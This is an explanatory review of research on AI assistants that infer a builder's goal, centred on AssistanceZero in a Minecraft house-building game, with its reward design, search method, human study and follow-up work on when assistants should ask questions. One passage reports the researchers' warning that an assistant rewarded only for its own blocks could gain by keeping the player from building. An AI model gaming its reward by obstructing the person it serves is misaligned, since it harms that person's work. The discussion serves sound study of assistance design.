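A builder can also learn what someone wants without conversation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan or receiving instructions. It watches which blocks the player places and breaks, predicts the rest of the house and starts building. Of all the building experiments, this is the strongest case for acting on a guess instead of asking. But unlike the architects in the earlier studies, the player can place blocks too, and every block the player adds shows the assistant part of the plan.

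### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues call the task the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG. It takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, the player and the assistant can each move one cell, place or break a block within reach, or do nothing. Both have unlimited blocks.

The targets are houses from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked. The researchers shrank the larger houses to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 cells and tested the assistant only on houses not used in its training. They estimate that there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of this kind.

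The task is easier than that number suggests, because almost all of those arrangements look nothing like a house. An assistant trained on many houses can predict that a wall will keep the same height and a roof will continue the way it began. The assistant needs hardly any knowledge of the plan to dig out the inside of a foundation the player has outlined, but it needs much more to add the final decorations.

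### A shared reward that only the player can see

MBAG is an assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant work towards a goal that only the person knows at first. Formally, the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a set Θ of possible goals. It starts with a randomly drawn state and goal θ. At each step t, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant takes an action aᴿ. The world then moves to a new state, and both players receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

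The person's choices can depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on the history h of states and actions so far. Together they try to maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In MBAG, the reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the target. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, then

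R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block action therefore earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text gives the signs as they are here.)

Suppose a cell in the target contains either stone or nothing, and the assistant gives stone a probability of p. Placing stone there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats doing nothing when p is above 50%. The rule for questions has the same kind of threshold, but here the alternative to guessing is to wait and watch.

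The reward subtracts nothing directly for the player's effort. If the player would finish the house anyway, the undiscounted points add up to the same total with or without an assistant. Help then raises the reward only because later points are discounted, by a factor that Laidlaw and colleagues set at 0.95 per step. A correct block counts as 1 if the assistant places it now, but as 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if the player places it ten steps later. Placing a wrong block now loses 1 point, and the player regains only about 0.60 by removing it ten steps later.

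### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO lets a program act, records the rewards that follow, and makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. This worked well when the program could see the target, and it completed 96% of a house in five minutes on its own.

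Without the target, the PPO assistant built 0.0% of the house in 1,000 test games with a simulated player. The player needed 203 block actions with the assistant and 200 without it.

A new assistant places blocks more or less at random, and almost all of them are wrong. If one block in 20 is right, each placement loses 0.9 points on average, while doing nothing loses none. The assistant can therefore learn to stop building long before it learns which blocks belong in a house. Once it stops, it gets little further evidence about which blocks are right.

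The rewards are also noisy because they include points from the player's actions, which the assistant hardly controls, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried rewarding PPO only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant trained this way could gain by keeping the player from building. The new reward, extra training to encourage correct placements, and the removal of the network's memory together raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2%.

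Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the player was building and how to respond from the same noisy signal. Teaching PPO to predict the house as a side task didn't help, and the best version with this addition built only 2.8% of the house. The prediction was of little use because PPO has no method for turning it into a plan.

### How AssistanceZero chooses a block

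AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero has the rules of the game, so its search can work out the position after any move and determine who won a finished game. An assistant in MBAG isn't told which blocks will earn points or what the player will do next, so its network has to predict both.

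The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- **The goal:** a probability for each of the ten block types in every cell of the finished house.
- **The player's next action:** a probability for every action the player could take.
- **The value:** an estimate of the total discounted reward still to come.
- **The policy:** a first suggestion of how promising each of the assistant's own actions is.

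The search then simulates short futures. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the player from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting state. It scores the blocks using the goal prediction. If the network gives stone an 80% chance in some cell and air 20%, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. When the search reaches a situation it hasn't examined, it stops and adds the network's estimate of the value of everything that would follow.

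To decide which action a to try next, the search compares

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of a in the futures tried so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. π(a) is the weight the policy gives to a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries across all actions. The constant c, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the search explores.

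Suppose the assistant can only place stone or wait. Placing stone has averaged 0.6 over six tries and has a policy value of 0.6. Waiting scored 0.5 on its only try and has a policy value of 0.4. One try is not much evidence, so the formula gives waiting a higher score, 1.03 against 0.83, and the search tries waiting again. The search runs through 100 imaginary futures in training, but only 20 in the tests so that the assistant can keep up with a live game. The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

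The network also updates its goal prediction inside these simulated futures. A simulated move by the player can make the rest of the house easier to predict, so the search can find that waiting for that move is better than building now.

#### Training the four predictions

The assistant plays many games with a simulated player, and after each batch the training program adjusts the network to reduce the sum of five losses:

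L = λ₁ KL(search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h)

The first term pulls the policy towards the search's choices. The second compares the value estimate V with G, the discounted reward that actually followed. The third penalises the network for giving a low probability to the true house, and the fifth for giving a low probability to the player's actual move. The training program has access to the true house, but the assistant never receives it as input. The λs weight the terms.

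The fourth term keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when it originally played that game. Without it, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had trained on most recently. In a smaller test, removing this term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, though each figure had a margin of error of about 5 points.

With the simulated player used for PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the player's block actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well in the tests when the researchers turned off the search and used only the policy, which had learned from the search's choices during training.

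### The simulated player

An assistant that learns from a person's actions needs a realistic idea of how people act. If it trains with a player who never hesitates or makes mistakes, it may mistake a real player's detour for a clue about the building.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half of the games, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the target. The two could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. The researchers then compared several kinds of simulated player with these recordings.

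| Player | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained to build fast | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, trained to build fast | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average negative log-likelihood of what people did when building alone. An error of 1.98 means the model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 14%. For the PPO player, that probability was about 5 in a million.

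The imitation model predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model starts from the imitation model's suggestions and uses search to pick moves that also make progress. It built at nearly the same speed as people, and assistants trained with it generally worked best with other simulated players too. The researchers used it for their main experiments.

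### How much work the assistant saved

The next comparison included two assistants that learned by imitation. One trained on 10,000 simulated games to predict the player's next move without seeing the target, then acted on the predictions it was confident in, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other started from this model and was trained further on examples to copy the experienced human helper. The researchers call it the SFT assistant, short for supervised fine-tuning.

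| Assistant | Player's block actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| SFT | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated player needed 27% fewer actions. The count includes blocks the player broke, so the 27% already accounts for cleaning up some of the assistant's mistakes.

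The SFT assistant is a weak baseline, though. It had only nine games with a human helper to imitate, while AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of simulated play. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the SFT assistant, but tuning can't make up for a lack of examples. The comparison shows that AssistanceZero gets much more out of a small set of recordings, but it doesn't show that imitation would fail with a large one.

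#### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a human study with sixteen participants. Each had a different house to build, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint that only they could see. They built it once for practice, then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the SFT assistant and with an expert human helper. The researchers varied the order of these four conditions because people get faster at a house they have built before. They told participants nothing about the assistants, including whether they differed.

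After each game with an assistant, participants rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The evidence is moderate because the study was small and used a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. It measured actions, but not the time participants spent watching the assistant or deciding whether its blocks were right.

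The expert couldn't see the blueprint either, so knowing the target doesn't explain the gap between 3.1 and 4.0. The expert may have drawn better conclusions from the same kind of evidence, or been better at staying out of the player's way.

None of the four conditions included an assistant that followed spoken or typed instructions or asked questions. The study shows that an assistant that infers the plan from the player's actions is better than no help, but it can't show whether this is better than a short conversation. A player who could take a few seconds at the start to say "stone walls, three high, flat roof" might have saved the assistant many guesses.

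### A broken block as an answer

In one game, the assistant built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest. Participants said this ability impressed them, and some described the assistant removing several wrong blocks after they had broken only one or two.

By breaking the block, the player showed the assistant how high the walls should be, although it had never asked. In human dialogues, people often did this with a short typed correction. Here the correction was also part of the repair, because the player had to remove that block anyway.

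The time a player loses to a correction depends on how far the assistant generalises from it. Suppose the assistant builds the walls of a seven-by-seven-block house one layer too high, which adds 24 blocks. At the 3 seconds per block assumed earlier, a player who has to break them all loses 72 seconds. If a question and its answer take 12 seconds, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 83% sure of the height. If the player breaks one block and the assistant then removes the other 23, the player loses only 3 seconds, so asking isn't worthwhile at any level of confidence.

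That calculation leaves out the time it takes to notice the mistake. If the player needs 15 seconds to walk over and compare the wall with the blueprint, the loss rises to 18 seconds and the assistant should ask when it is less than 33% sure. A player who is busy on the roof may not look at the wall for several minutes. Tests with the simulated player reveal little of this problem because the simulated player receives the contents of the whole grid at every step, while a real player sees only what is in view.

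A broken block can also mean several things. The player may want a lower wall, a window, a different material in that spot, or a gap for a chimney. The assistant has to choose between these using what it knows about houses, so a player with an unusual design may have to break more blocks before it understands. Typing "one lower all the way round" takes longer than breaking a block, but is less likely to be misunderstood.

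### When actions can't correct a wrong guess

Correction by action works only if the player can take an action that would change the assistant's guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a small block game with no such action. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, A or B, starting from a stack of two blocks. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

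The person wants A and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone and choose at random between equally good moves. It therefore expects this move with certainty if the goal is A and half the time if it is B. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the new probability is only 0.33, so the robot finishes shape B. Putting a block on top would not help, because that move fits only B. Whenever b starts below one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong shape.

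The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Listeners in the picture game behind Build What I Mean used the same reasoning when they took "green" to mean the square. This reasoning works only if the robot is right about how the person chooses.

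The example leaves out breaking blocks, which players in MBAG can do, so a real player could object that way. Still, it shows that a strong expectation can make an assistant ignore evidence from the player's actions when one word would have resolved the question. Timing is also difficult. *MindZero* (2026), which tests an assistant that watches someone assemble two coloured blocks, notes that an assistant that infers the goal late has little left to help with, while a wrong early inference can set the task back a lot when the assistant has to change course.

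### Treating messages as moves

MBAG gave the assistant no way to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the same framework would reward questions if the assistant could send messages. They outline a version for chat assistants, in which the person and the assistant take turns sending messages until the person ends the conversation. One language model plays the person, whose task is hidden from the assistant. A second model, which knows the task, judges at the end whether the assistant completed it.

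They argue that an assistant trained this way is rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation. A question earns no reward by itself, but it can raise the final reward by revealing the task. Chat assistants are usually trained partly on people's ratings of single replies, which the researchers say discourages questions. They expect the difference to be greatest when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages.

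An assistant can learn something like this without language. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two trained agents had to collect certain objects, and only one of them, the principal, knew which. The assistant learned to move into the principal's field of view, in effect asking about an object. The principal stepped closer only if the object was one to collect. The experiment had only eight possible tasks.

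The argument doesn't guarantee that the assistant will ask a sensible number of questions, however. The reward in MBAG penalizes lost time only through the discount and doesn't penalize demands on the player's attention at all, so an assistant could learn to ask about every detail if answers came quickly. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty for making the player read and answer questions.

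#### Tests of the idea in conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add such a price. They define an assistance game in which questions, answers and corrections are all actions, with costs that the user can set. Their assistant, REVOIR, doesn't learn a policy by playing many games. At each turn, a language model lists several things the user might want, imagines how the user would reply in each case, and uses the results to estimate two values:

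V(act) = expected reward now + expected reward after a correction − cost of the correction

V(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

The assistant asks only if asking has a higher value than acting. If the user can't correct the assistant, the correction terms drop out of the formula and the value of acting falls. The formula expresses what the walls example showed, that a guess the user can easily correct is also a way to gather information.

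In a simulated kitchen, the assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44%, although it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

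In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the researchers gave an ordinary language model more time to reason before replying. The model mostly asked fewer clarifying questions, apparently because it spent the extra time working out an answer.

Other work tests different parts of the proposal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that people revise as they talk, and keeps a ranked list of what the user may want. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) has models practise with each other to learn when a question is worth asking. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is closest to the outlined training method. It trains chat assistants over several turns with a simulated user, and the judge is given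 the user's goal.

The idea therefore has some support in conversation, but none of these experiments tested it in a building game like MBAG. REVOIR's users were simulated, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it began to cook. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave to future research the case where both the user and the assistant act in the world. A direct test would give the MBAG assistant a chat window, penalize it for the time the player spends reading and typing, and see whether it asks how high the walls should be or builds them and waits for the player to correct it by breaking a block.
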